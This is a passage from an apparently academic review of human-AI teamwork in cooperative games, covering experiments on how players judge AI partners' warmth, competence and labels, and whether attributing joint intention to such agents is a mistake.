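Most people who played with both Omit and Ignorant preferred Omit, though their teams scored about the same with either agent. With 5 targets, Ignorant's teams had the highest score and Omit's came close behind. With 15, Omit's teams scored slightly more, but the difference was too small to count as evidence that they did better. Ignorant caught more points than any other agent, but people scored least when they played with it. Omit caught fewer points, and its partners scored enough extra to roughly make up the difference. Of the people who had played with both, 82 per cent preferred Omit with 5 targets and 71 per cent with 15. The comparison is good evidence that an agent's conduct can matter to players even when the team's score hardly changes.

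The other variants appear to have lowered the team's score more. Mayer and colleagues recommend only Ignorant and Omit to designers who put the team's score first. Players' own scores were highest with Delay when there were 5 targets and with Bottom-Feeder when there were 15, but these gains were smaller than the agent's losses.

The results for Bottom-Feeder also show that players don't simply reward sacrifice. With 5 targets, it behaves almost like Omit because it has few targets to choose from. With 15, it passes up valuable targets that the player could never reach in time. Players then rated it less competent than any other agent, including Ignorant, and chose it only 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent.

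### Which impressions went with the choice

To find out what lay behind these choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model in which only the differences between two agents count:

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = β₀ + β₁(x₁ − y₁) + β₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

P(X) is the probability that the player chooses agent X over agent Y. Each pair x and y holds the two agents' values on one measure, such as a score or a rating, and β is that measure's weight. The constant β₀ allows for a preference for whichever agent came first.

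A large gap between the player's score and the agent's made players less likely to choose the agent. In games with 5 targets, "steals", in which the agent caught a target the player had been chasing, had the same effect. Neither the player's score nor the agent's had a clear effect on its own. Mayer and colleagues conclude that performance did not drive preferences, but their statistics for these two scores are too inconclusive to rule out an effect.

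The next table gives the weights for players' ratings. A dash means that the evidence for an effect was weak or absent.

| Statement | 5 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| "The bot and I were a team." | 1.34 | – |
| "The bot understood my intentions." | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| "The bot and I had a similar playing style." | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| "I understood the bot's intentions." | – | 0.42 |
| "The bot was easy to play with" | – | 1.01 |
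| "The bot was fun to play with." | – | 1.72 |
| "The bot was competent." | – | – |
| "I contributed more to the team's performance." | – | – |

Only the ratings of feeling understood and having a similar style predicted players' choices at both densities. Together, the ratings predicted 84 per cent of choices with 5 targets and 81 per cent with 15, while measures from the games predicted 62 per cent. The ratings did better partly because players gave them just before choosing, and someone who has just called one agent more fun is likely to pick it. The statements also overlap, so "team" may have shown no effect with 15 targets only because "fun" and "easy" had already captured it.

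The ratings of understanding had a real basis here, since players rated Ignorant lowest and it is the only agent that lacks information about the player's target. But the other four agents do not have to infer anything, because the game passes the player's click directly to them, whereas a Hanabi partner has to work out what a hint was for.

One player explained a preference by saying that the agent "would get out of the way and let me grab the target," which the player thought was how teammates behave. This behavior meets part of Bratman's third condition, since the agent fits its plans to the player's. But if a player clicks on a target that Omit has almost reached, Omit abandons it, and it would do so every time even if the player never gave way in return. Omit also has no plan for the two of them, only a list of targets to avoid.

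The players' dislike of unequal scores should also be interpreted with care, because the screen showed the player's and the agent's scores separately alongside the team's. This may have led players to compare themselves with a partner they were supposed to be helping. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* reports a related reaction in a bargaining game, where people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than those from a human.

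### Coins and the agents' regard for others

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies, with 501 people in total, that used the mixed-motive game Coins. The players' interests partly conflict in Coins, so a player has reason to doubt the other's good will. In Hanabi, by contrast, an agent cannot gain points at its partner's expense.

Two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins in both colours appear. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Taking every coin is tempting, but both players do better if each collects only their own colour.

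McKee and colleagues varied how much the agents cared about this loss. During training, an agent maximised

U = r_self cos θ + r_other sin θ,

where r_self is its own reward and r_other is its partner's. With θ = 0°, only its own points count, and taking the partner's coin is worth 1. With θ = 45°, both players' points count equally, at about 0.71 each. The same coin is then worth 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the agent learns to leave it. The selfish agents never learned to do so.

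The researchers also varied skill. After training, they made one version of each agent "tremble" by replacing half of its moves with random ones. This gave them four agents, a steady and a trembling version of both the selfish and the prosocial agent.

In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. McKee and colleagues combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. Psychologists use these two dimensions to describe how people judge each other. *Out of sync* (2026) notes that people commonly find AI teammates competent but lacking in warmth.

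In Coins, the agents' training had a large effect on how warm they seemed to players. On a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4, players rated the prosocial agents' warmth at 2.52 on average and the selfish agents' at 0.75. Trembling had a smaller effect on perceived competence, which averaged 2.53 for the steady agents and 2.00 for the trembling ones.

### Preferences that players state and preferences they act on

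After every second round of the target game, players also said which of the last two agents they preferred. This is a stated preference. It did not affect which agents they played with next, and players may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In *Controllable Complementarity*, players chose their partner for the tenth round, which is a revealed preference because the choice had consequences.

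The second study, with 99 people, repeated the first under rules that gave both players 2 extra points for every coin collected, so that nobody lost points. The third kept these rules and tested revealed preference. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent and rated it, and only afterwards learned that there would be another round, which they could play with the same agent or alone.

The table shows the share of variation in preferences, from 0 to 1, that three kinds of information explained. The third study used a different formula for this share, so its figures are best compared only with each other.

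| Study | Which agent it was | Player's score | Perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated preference | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| 2: stated preference, no losses | 0.403 | 0.214 | 0.496 |
| 3: staying with the agent or playing alone | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.242 |

Players' impressions predicted their preferences better than their scores did, even after a penalty for using two ratings instead of one number. Warmth accounted for most of this predictive power. In the third study, each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would stay with the agent. When the model also included the score, both warmth and score predicted preferences, but warmth had the larger effect in all three studies.

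The score may have done poorly because players had only a rough idea of how many points they had. The screen showed the last three coins collected but no running total. A player's sense that the agent was well-intentioned may partly have been an estimate of how many points they had lost because of the agent. Showing the total would help to test this.

In the first two studies, when two agents seemed equally warm, people preferred the one that seemed less competent, the opposite of what McKee and colleagues expected. In the third, perceived competence had no significant effect on whether people stayed. According to the main text, the effect was significant once the model included the score, but the p-value in the appendix is 0.44.

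McKee and colleagues leave open why competence was a disadvantage. A skilful selfish agent may take more of the player's coins, which would fit players' preference for the trembling selfish agent over the steady one. If this is the reason, competence should not be a disadvantage in agents that leave other people's coins alone. Under the rules of the second study it should even help, because the player gets 2 points for each coin such an agent collects in its own colour. Analysing the selfish and prosocial agents separately would test this.

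In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), observers who had nothing to lose preferred robot teams that seemed warm (a coefficient of 0.74) and competent (0.92). The robots' actual performance mattered much less (0.12). So impressions can outweigh performance even when the game is not a contest, but whether people want a capable partner seems to depend on how it might use its skill.

### What players attribute when they call an agent warm

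McKee and colleagues describe warmth as a judgement of how well another's goals and interests fit one's own. Players judged the Coins agents fairly accurately by that definition, because the agents they found warm had been trained to value the player's points as much as their own.

Believing that an agent's aims fit one's own is weaker than believing that it shares a commitment. Two prosocial players can collect their own coins at opposite ends of the room, each pleased that the other is doing well, without doing anything together. Likewise, in Gilbert's shopping example, each friend's intention to go is not enough to make it a joint activity. The aims may also fit only because of the game's rules. A selfish agent would leave the player's coins alone too if they were worth nothing to it, and the player might find the agent pleasant.

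In comments about the Coins agents, players expressed strong feelings about how partners should treat each other. One who thought a prosocial agent was "too nice" felt bad about taking its points. Another was furious with a selfish agent "when we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors." These players judged themselves or the agent by a standard of fairness. But neither described a broken agreement, and people can feel guilty or cheated even with strangers.

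Attig and colleagues measured warmth separately from the sense of being a team. They argue that an agent that seems incapable is unlikely to feel like a real teammate, however good its relationship with the player. Less competent agents were popular in Coins, which suggests that players were choosing a harmless co-player more than a teammate.

Players may accept an agent as part of the team without holding it to a commitment. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a public goods game, where each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Those who played with an AI found it trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Most would not have blamed it for a failure. If they had thought it owed them a contribution, they would probably have blamed it for failing to make one.

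A version of Coins could directly test whether players judge an agent's commitment separately from its warmth. The player and the agent would agree beforehand to stay in their own halves of the room. One agent would value the player's points as much as its own and cross the line whenever it saw a coin in its own colour, which loses the player no points under the original rules. Another would stay on its side unless the player agreed to a change. If players found both agents equally warm but complained that the first had let them down, they would be judging its commitment as well as its warmth.

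## The same partner described as human or as machine

Players who rate an AI partner usually know that it is an AI, and this knowledge may affect the rating as much as the partner's behaviour does. To separate the two effects, some researchers keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what people believe about it. *Choosing human team-mates* (2011) describes an early experiment of this kind. Forty people played a real-time cooperative game with the same AI, described as either a human or a machine, and they reported more enjoyment and more cooperation when they thought it was a person.

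*Reading #2* (2012), a student's notes on Tim Merritt and Kevin McGee's paper *Protecting Artificial Team-Mates*, mentions a similar result from earlier research. Players found the AI frustrating and unfairly blamed it for the team's mistakes. When they believed the same AI was a person, they felt the teamwork was better and that their partner was taking more risks for the team. Taking risks for the team means putting a shared goal ahead of one's own safety, so the players came close to attributing a joint intention to their partner.

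### Drawing fire for a partner

Merritt and McGee compared what players said they had done for a partner with what the game recorded. Their 32 participants each played two sessions of a cooperative game, one with a presumed human and one with an AI. According to *Reading #2*, the team had to capture a computer-controlled gunner by tagging it in the back without getting shot. A player could draw fire away from their partner by yelling at the gunner, which made it more likely to turn towards the player who yelled.

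Players overwhelmingly said that they had yelled to draw fire more often for the partner described as human. The game logs showed that they had done it more often for the partner described as an AI, by about 30 per cent according to *Reading #2*. One possible explanation in the notes is that helping a person is more emotionally rewarding and so carries more weight in memory. Players may also have been describing how they think one ought to treat a person.

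The logs are not proof that players cared more about the AI, because a yell can be a tactic as well as a favour. A gunner who turns towards the player exposes its back to the partner. Still, players were wrong about which partner had received more yells.

This is a reason to distrust statements such as "I supported the agent" as a measure of how much a player helped. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, students rated themselves about 5 out of 6 on this statement with every partner, and nobody compared their answers with their moves. Ratings of the partner may be more accurate, since players have to watch what a partner does but may hardly notice their own habits, though Merritt and McGee's comparison doesn't test this.

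### Deceived players in a zombie game

*Designing Persuasively using Playful Elements* (Wehbe, 2021) includes a study that Wehbe first published with Edward Lank and Lennart Nacke in 2017 as *Left Them 4 Dead*. Thirty people played *Left 4 Dead 2*, a shooting game in which four survivors must rely on each other to escape from zombies. The researchers told a third of them the opposite of the truth about their three teammates.

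| | Teammates were people | Teammates were AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant believed they were people | 10 | 5 |
| Participant believed they were AI | 5 | 10 |

The researchers took care to keep the two kinds of session alike. Three assistants sat in the room in every session. If the participant's teammates were AI, the assistants played separate games, so that the sound of keys and mice wouldn't reveal the difference. Nobody could talk to or message teammates, and the characters kept their default names. The facilitator who sat with the participant didn't know about the deception either.

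Participants preferred human teammates but rarely questioned what they had been told about who they were playing with. One participant, who wrongly believed that the teammates were people, described one as aggressive, one as defensive and one as somewhere in between. After learning that they were programs, the participant insisted, "I still hold to my point that Zoey knew where she was going." Another participant who had been deceived in the same way felt that the teammates had supported each other and weren't selfish.

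Behaviour also influenced whether teammates seemed human. Participants saw skilful play, leadership and retreating from danger as human traits, and some thought teammates who gave up the lead too easily must be AI. The characters' recorded lines, such as thanks and warnings, also made them seem more real, although the lines were the same whoever controlled the character.

The label then affected how participants judged mistakes. They forgave people's errors because people make mistakes, but held an AI's errors against it. Wehbe calls this a double standard. Because the same mistake may reduce goodwill towards an AI more than towards a person, the effects of label and behaviour can't simply be added together.

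Participants also felt that they owed more to human teammates. One said of dying carelessly, "If there's an actual human player, I'm ruining someone else's experience." The same person felt less obligation to AI teammates, but still some. Another called AI teammates "walking ammunition boxes" but thought they were worth keeping alive. These comments come closer to Gilbert's joint commitment than most questionnaire statements do, because they concern what partners owe each other. Still, not wanting to spoil a stranger's game may be ordinary courtesy, which doesn't require commitment to a shared plan.

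People don't always treat teammates better when they believe those teammates are human. One participant checked the connection data to confirm that the others were people, then deserted the team for fun, explaining that annoying bots is less funny. Another had been told that the teammates were AI, and ignored and abandoned them when they were in fact people.

The interviews can show what kinds of reaction occur but not how common they are. Two of the four groups had only five members, and Wehbe doesn't count reactions by group. Some participants also commented on what they would have done if they had known the truth. One thought they would have played more seriously for human teammates. Merritt and McGee's players believed something similar about themselves, but it didn't match their logs.

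### A label that made no difference to contributions

In the public goods experiment from *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, first posted in January 2026, groups of three people and one program played ten rounds. The researchers told 114 of the 236 participants that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

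For each token a player contributes, the group gains half a token, but the contributor gets back only 0.375 and so loses 0.625. If all players contribute all their tokens, each ends the round with 150 instead of 100. But any one player could do better by keeping their own tokens and still sharing in the return on the others' contributions.

Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whether the program was labelled human or AI. Averaged over the game, people contributed 0.4 tokens less with a supposed AI than with a supposed human (90 per cent confidence interval: 3.75 less to 2.95 more). The researchers had chosen 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, and their test ruled out an effect that large.

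This precision calls for caution because the researchers had not registered the equivalence test in advance, and their analysis treats the three people in a group as independent, although they all saw and reacted to the same totals. There were only about 80 groups. Of the 236 participants, 44 doubted what they had been told about the group. Leaving them out did not produce a significant label effect, but it made the estimate less precise.

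The study also does not show that a partner's behaviour matters more than its label. Whether the program contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the previous round's average made no significant difference to people's contributions either. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done. In Hanabi or Overcooked, a player sees every move the partner makes and has far more to praise or blame.

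Having other people in the group may matter too. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* cites 2025 research by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

The questionnaire showed little effect of the label. Ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly. People with a supposed AI in the group agreed less that they had adjusted to what the others expected of them (p = 0.031), but this was one of eight statements, and eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time.

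Only participants who had been told that the fourth player was an AI rated that player, and they saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Participants who had been told it was human might not have seen it as much of a teammate either, if asked, because it was just an anonymous contributor to a pot.

### Joint agency with a robot

Some researchers measure how people perceive time instead of using questionnaires. When people act deliberately, the interval between the action and its effect usually seems shorter to them than it is. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as an indirect sign that someone feels in control of the effect.

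*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants tapped a touchpad to trigger a tone, with either a person or a computer behind a curtain as their partner. Participants thought their partner could also trigger the tone, but only they could. With the computer as a partner, binding disappeared even when participants were convinced that they had caused the tone.

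Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, studied the sense of joint agency, the feeling of control people have when they act with others to change something around them. Participants working with iCub, a humanoid robot, experienced joint agency when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent, but not as a mechanical artifact. Recordings of brain activity suggested that this was because people predicted the sensory effects of the "intentional" robot's actions about as accurately as those of their own.

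The way a partner is described can also affect how quickly people respond. In an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues, a person and a robot shared a task in which each responded to a different signal. People with a partner in this task tend to respond more slowly when their signal appears on the partner's side, as if they were keeping the partner's response in mind. Participants slowed in this way when they believed that a neural network in the robot's body controlled its responses using camera images, but not when they believed that an outside computer was triggering the same robot in a fixed sequence.

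*The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* offers another explanation for that result. The second description took away the robot's apparent intentions, but it also moved the source of its actions from the body beside the participant to a computer elsewhere, and either change could have removed the effect.

*Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, by Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026), also qualifies the 2024 result with iCub. A hidden person controlled the robot, so its movements had human timing. Participants learned in one session that a person was in control, and in another the researchers told them that the robot was pre-programmed. In both sessions, people judged the intervals after the robot's actions much as they judged those after their own. The researchers conclude that human movement patterns may be enough to create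 joint agency, whatever intentions people attribute to the robot.

Perhaps a description matters most when people can learn little from the movements. But the 2026 conclusion relies on finding no difference between people's own actions and the robot's, which could also mean that the study missed a real difference. The researchers expected participants to attribute less intentionality to the pre-programmed robot but did nothing further to bring this about. An exploratory analysis also suggested that people disengaged from the joint action earlier with the robot than with a human partner.

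Binding may not mean the same thing with every partner. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked how two people acted together but not how a person and a computer did. Even a reliable measure of joint agency would capture a feeling of control, which a player could have without believing the partner was committed to anything.

### Calling an AI a teammate or a tool

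Even when people know their partner is an AI, a label can also suggest what kind of partner it is. In the last of three studies in *What's in a Name?* (2026), published in the journal *Human Factors*, 505 students read about an AI joining their work team. Those who read that it was a "teammate" attributed more agency (abilities such as planning and setting goals) and more capacity for feelings to it than those who read that it was a "tool".

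Calling the AI a "teammate" did not make it more welcome overall. The label led students to see more agency in the AI, which raised their ratings of usefulness, ease of interaction and willingness to interact by about 0.1 points each on a seven-point scale. But once the researchers accounted for how much mind students saw in the AI, the label lowered the same ratings by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35 points. The researchers suggest that the word may make people feel their jobs are threatened.

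In an earlier study with 485 students, the contrast between "teammate" and "support" was weaker. The AI's perceived agency averaged 4.68 as a teammate and 4.35 as support (p = 0.062). Human newcomers averaged 5.87, and the label made no difference to their ratings. Nobody in these two studies worked with an actual AI, and *What's in a Name?* acknowledges that framing may have its strongest effect when people read only a brief description. A single word can therefore make people more likely to attribute goals to a partner before it has done anything, but playing a few games together might undo the effect.

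Labels can also change what people do. According to ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University found that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors in work said to come from an "AI employee" than in work said to come from a chatbot. Catching errors is different from contributing to a common pot or drawing fire, and the three results don't establish a general rule about how labels affect behaviour.

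The evidence about what people report is more consistent. Believing that a partner was human raised enjoyment and perceived cooperation in the 2011 experiment, and the word "teammate" raised perceived agency. But trust and cohesion hardly changed in the public goods game, where nobody could see what the partner did.

A partner's behaviour clearly affects how people see it even when the label stays the same. Students in Attig and colleagues' study felt much more like a team with Piers than with Rainbow, although they knew that both were programs. In Mayer and colleagues' target game, all the partners were presented as bots, and players felt least understood by the one that ignored their choices.

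It is still unknown how much a human label would add to such ratings in Hanabi or Overcooked. Attig and colleagues' students already knew which partners were human when they rated them slightly above Piers. Asking the students the same questions before the disclosure would show how much of that gap remains.

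## Whether seeing joint intention in these agents is a mistake

A player who says "we were a team" about a program may seem to have misunderstood what the program is. The argument behind this suspicion has four steps:

1. A joint intention requires either intentions that interlock, as Bratman describes, or a mutual commitment, as Gilbert describes.
2. The agents in these games have neither.
3. Players attribute a joint intention to them.
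4. Therefore, the players are mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Some philosophers require less for acting together, and others would attribute more to the agents than their code seems to contain. But the weakest premise is the claim about what players believe.

### Acting together without a joint intention

Small children tidy up toys together and bounce a ball together on a trampoline. Yet Bratman's conditions require each partner to have intentions about the other's intentions, which may be beyond a two-year-old. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, describes a less demanding kind of joint action, in which the partners share a goal but not an intention. Amin and Bertram share the goal of getting a heavy barrel into a boat if:

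- both direct their actions at getting it there;
- each can identify the other, and not merely as "whoever else is moving the barrel";
- each expects the other to work towards that outcome;
- each expects the barrel to end up in the boat through their combined efforts.

These expectations don't have to be beliefs. Infants' eye movements suggest that they anticipate what other people are aiming at, and Butterfill counts such expectations as long as they also guide action sensibly. The partners also don't have to know that they share a goal.

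Some Hanabi agents nearly meet these conditions. If their predictions count as expectations, Eger's agent expects the player to act on its hints, and the level-1 off-belief agent expects the score to come from both players' moves.

Blomberg (2015), in *Shared Goals and Development*, found a gap in this account. Sharing a goal should lead partners to choose means that suit acting together, such as lifting opposite ends of the barrel. Blomberg gives a counterexample to show that the four conditions cannot ensure this, then proposes an amendment that still requires little of the partners' minds. The gap matters in Overcooked. Passing onions works better in Counter Circuit, but the agents that Biswas and colleagues tested left most of the players' onions on the counter there. The agents pursued the shared goal mostly by means that suited a cook working alone.

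Butterfill (2016), in *Joint Action*, also considers cases where partners look more united than they are. Two sisters on a plane tacitly agree to block the aisle to take revenge on a drunken group behind them. On another plane, two strangers also block the aisle. Each has noticed that the other is unlikely to move and stands where they will fill the remaining gap, without guessing that the other is doing the same. The strangers seem to be acting together, but each sees the other only as a "conveniently stationary and sufficiently bulky object". Butterfill concludes that there is more than one kind of joint action, and that some kinds depend on how the partners see the situation.

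A player who fits their route around MEP, the Overcooked agent that always circles counterclockwise, is in a similar position. They may be relying on the agent to move predictably, much as people rely on a revolving door, even though a spectator would see two cooks working smoothly together.

*A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) requires even less of the partners. Someone lifting one handle of a picnic basket has to keep in mind the goal and their own task, and realise that doing their task alone won't achieve the goal. Vesper and colleagues sum this up as "ME + X", where X may be another agent or some other force. In the simplest cases, the person doesn't need to think about X's task or see X as having intentions. By the same reasoning, a player could pass onions to an agent for a whole game without forming any view about its mind.

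These accounts treat both partners alike. In *From tools to social agents*, Strasser (2020) argues that a joint action can also be asymmetric, where the machine meets only minimal conditions for agency and coordination. In *Distributed responsibility in human-machine interactions* (2021), Strasser counts an artificial agent as a social partner if it uses social abilities and adds to a two-way exchange of social information. A Hanabi agent that chooses hints to help the player and interprets the player's hints in return has a fair claim to be a social partner, and a stronger one than an Overcooked cook that ignores what the player puts out.

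Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, accept that such a machine differs from a human partner in an important way. They agree with Bratman that real collaboration requires both partners to intend the end. Two people making a hollandaise sauce are not truly collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint, however well they divide the work. A machine doesn't choose its ends either, because its designer or user sets them. Strasser and Wilby therefore suggest treating it as fully rational about means but unable to evaluate or reconsider ends. This description, which they applied to artificial systems in general, fits today's language models less well because they can question a goal that a user gives them. But it remains true of a Hanabi agent trained only to score points.

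None of this overturns the claim that joint intention requires interlocking intentions or mutual commitment. Butterfill presents shared goals as a second kind of joint action and does not reject Bratman's account. In this second kind, a shared goal coordinates what the partners do, but does not coordinate their longer-term plans or settle how they bargain. Vesper and colleagues likewise explain how people act together without trying to define joint action. In these accounts, expecting a partner to do something does not mean that the partner is obliged to do it. Still, a player who says "the agent and I made that soup together" may be right in one of these weaker senses, even if the two had no joint intention.

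### Whether a useful description makes an intention real

Daniel Dennett's work gives a reason to hesitate over the second premise, that the agents have no joint intention, even though it seems obvious to anyone who has read their code. As Strasser and Wilby explain, Dennett distinguishes three stances people can take to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, they would predict SmartBot's next move from the state of the computer's circuits. From the design stance, they would assume the program works as designed and predict the move from its rules. From the intentional stance, they would suppose that SmartBot wants to complete the red stack, believes its leftmost card is the red 1, and will therefore play it.

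Dennett holds that the intentional stance can be appropriate for a chess computer because it successfully predicts the computer's moves. On this view, a system has the intentions that best predict its behaviour. SmartBot could therefore have intentions even though it consists of rules, just as a person can have intentions even though they consist of cells.

This is a good defence of players who attribute goals to an agent. It may also cover some who think the agent understands them, if that helps them predict how it will respond to a hint. But it covers attributing joint intention only if doing so also improves predictions, and with these agents it rarely would. A player who assumes that Piers wants points and plays any card that is likely enough to be playable can anticipate most of its moves. Assuming that Piers is also committed to the player doesn't improve those predictions. With an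 agent trained on the score, assuming commitment could even make predictions worse, because the player would expect the agent to finish a division of labour that it will abandon as soon as it can expect more points from doing something else.

Training selects two copies of a self-play agent as a pair, and they share a private code, so an observer might predict them best by treating them as one team with a single plan. By Dennett's standard, that would be a reason to credit the pair with something like a joint intention. But a person who replaces one copy doesn't share the code, so predictions that treat the person and the remaining copy as one team fail.

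Strasser and Wilby have a different worry, which is that the intentional stance works for such a system only within the domain its designers had in mind. A human cook who means to make soup with a friend will also know what to do if the friend burns a hand, whereas an Overcooked agent has no response to anything outside the game. They also note that some philosophers think anything that acts intentionally may be responsible for what it does, which seems wrong for current machines. Dennett avoids this by reserving a separate "personal stance" for ethical matters. Gilbert's joint commitment falls outside the intentional stance for a similar reason, because it involves an obligation, although not a moral one. Correctly predicting that the agent will keep cooking does not show that it has an obligation to the player to do so.

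### An agent that represents a "we"

The second premise is true of the agents in the main Hanabi and Overcooked studies, but not because of a limit on what programs can represent. In 2021, Wu and colleagues built agents for a cooking game that infer which part of the job each partner is working on. Each agent then simulates a central planner that directs everyone working on the same part. *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) took the idea further with a model inspired by Gilbert's theory.

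Each agent in their Imagined We model reasons as if a single mind controlled the whole team. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) gives the general form:

Pr(B, D, I) = Pr(B) × Pr(D) × Pr(I | B, D),

where B stands for what "we" believe, D for what "we" want and I for what "we" intend. The last factor makes the intention depend on the beliefs and desires. No such group mind exists, and each agent has its own version of it. If the versions match, the agents can coordinate.

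Tang and colleagues applied the model to the hunting game already described. Every hunter can see the whole field, so the only thing left to work out is which prey "we" are after. At each time step, a hunter does the following:

1. It keeps a probability for each prey being the team's target, and picks a target at random according to these probabilities.
2. It works out how *all* the hunters should move to catch that prey, as if it controlled every one of them. It then makes its own move and expects the others to make theirs.
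3. It observes how everyone actually moved and updates the probabilities.

The update follows Bayes' rule,

P(G | A) ∝ P(A | G) · P(G),

where G is a possible target, A is the movement of the whole team, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose there are two prey and a hunter begins undecided, at 50 per cent each. The team then moves in a way that would be three times as likely if "we" were chasing the prey on the left. The hunter's probability for that prey rises to 75 per cent, and a second movement of the same kind raises it to 90 per cent. The hunter's own moves count as evidence too, so even a random first choice can start the team towards agreement. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (2020) had already demonstrated this with two hunters.

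In the 2022 experiment, 33 students played in 11 teams of three. Each student had their own screen and controller, and teammates could not talk. They chased one, two or four computer-controlled stags, and every touch earned the team a point. The stags were faster than the hunters, so a team did best if everyone chased the same one. Tang and colleagues ran the same task with Imagined We hunters and with reward-sharing hunters, which were trained separately for each number of stags. The Imagined We hunters used the movement skills learned for a single stag and chose a target by inference.

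More stags made it more tempting for hunters to split up. The reward-sharing teams' scores fell as the number of stags rose from one to two and again from two to four. The Imagined We teams' scores did not change significantly (p = 0.331), and people scored higher with four stags than with one or two. People also had the largest share of long touches, followed by the Imagined We teams and then the reward-sharing teams. Long touches suggest that the hunters had cornered a stag rather than just brushed against it. Tang and colleagues thought of this measure only after the experiment, but neither the people nor the programs had been optimizing for it.

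They also conclude that people and Imagined We hunters kept to a common target more consistently than reward-sharing hunters. The results with two stags support this. With four stags, the paper's text reports a difference in the opposite direction, which may be a writing error.

The model always treats the three hunters as one group, while people may have left two hunters in control of one stag and sent the third after another. Tang and colleagues suggest that this flexibility explains why only people gained from having more stags to chase.

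They then replaced one person in each recorded human game with a program. The team's touches were spread across the stags more like the original team's when the program was an Imagined We hunter than when it was a reward-sharing hunter, but the people in the recordings could not react to their new partner. In the fuller study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, people played live with both kinds of hunter. Teams that included Imagined We hunters matched all-human teams in performance and "teaming experience", while adding more reward-sharing hunters lowered both. In one recorded game, two people chased the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different one, until one of the people gave up the joint chase too.

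Because performance and experience fell together, players may again have been judging how well the hunt went, although the result seems to show that people notice whether a partner has a "we" in its design. Coordinated hunting is also possible without such a design. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* found that apparently elaborate coordination among simulated predators came from a fairly simple mapping between situations and actions. The comparison by Tang and colleagues therefore favours their model over one method of reward sharing, but cannot show that every team that hunts well has a joint intention.

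It is also debatable how much of a joint intention the Imagined We hunters have. They largely meet several of Bratman's conditions, since each hunter aims at a catch by the whole team, fits its part to the others' and tends to drop a target when the others turn away from it. But they have no common knowledge of their intentions, because each hunter just assumes that the others are cooperating. It would interpret the movements of a partner with no interest in the team as evidence about what "we" want.

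The model falls further short of Gilbert's standard. An Imagined We hunter changes target whenever its probabilities lead it to, without seeking the others' agreement, and it cannot represent a partner's right to object. Tang and colleagues nonetheless say that the hunters achieve joint commitment when their versions of "we" converge.

With a single stag, the two kinds of hunter behave identically, because there is no target to infer and Tang and colleagues gave both the same movement policy. Someone who had played only that version could be right only by luck if they said that one hunter shared an intention with them and the other did not. The games in the user studies often have the same limitation, because they rarely give an agent an attractive alternative to a joint plan.

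### Whether players believe it

The third premise, that players attribute joint intention to the agents, relies mostly on questionnaires. But most of the questionnaire statements measure how players evaluate the team or whether they attribute understanding to the agent. The off-belief agents' high ratings were sums of six answers, none about commitment. In the study by Attig and colleagues, the statement closest to commitment was about whether the agent put aside its goals, and players felt less sure how to answer it than any other statement. Vesper and colleagues' picnic basket example also suggests that good cooperation is not evidence that a player sees the partner as having intentions at all.

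There is better evidence that people readily see *cooperation* in how others move. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) showed people nine scenes in which hunters could go after a stag or hares, and asked them to judge who was working with whom as each scene unfolded. A model that used Bayes' rule to weigh the possible teams matched people's judgements well. In one scene, people saw more cooperation than the model predicted, and raising the model's prior probability of cooperation brought its predictions closer to their judgements. If players also expect cooperation from the start, they may see an AI partner as part of a team on very little evidence.

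But these participants only watched the game, and judging that two hunters are after the same stag is different from judging that neither may leave without the other's consent. Some players' comments come closer to the second judgment, such as the complaint that CoMeDi broke a "flow", or one *Left 4 Dead 2* player's feeling that they owed AI teammates at least something. A few remarks can't establish how common such beliefs are.

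The argument gives good reason to think that a player would be wrong to see a joint commitment in SmartBot, Piers or an agent trained only on the score. It gives much less reason to think that many players have made this mistake, because a player who gives Piers a high team rating may just mean that it was easy to play with, which can be true without any joint commitment.

### Behaviour that would reveal a belief in commitment

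An experiment could test what players believe by giving the agent a reason to leave its task. Suppose a player and an agent in Counter Circuit agree before the round that the player will pass onions and the agent will cook them. Halfway through, a coin appears at the far end of the kitchen, and the player knows that the coin is worth more to the agent than its share of the next soup. The player must decide whether to leave the next onion on the counter or carry it to the pot.

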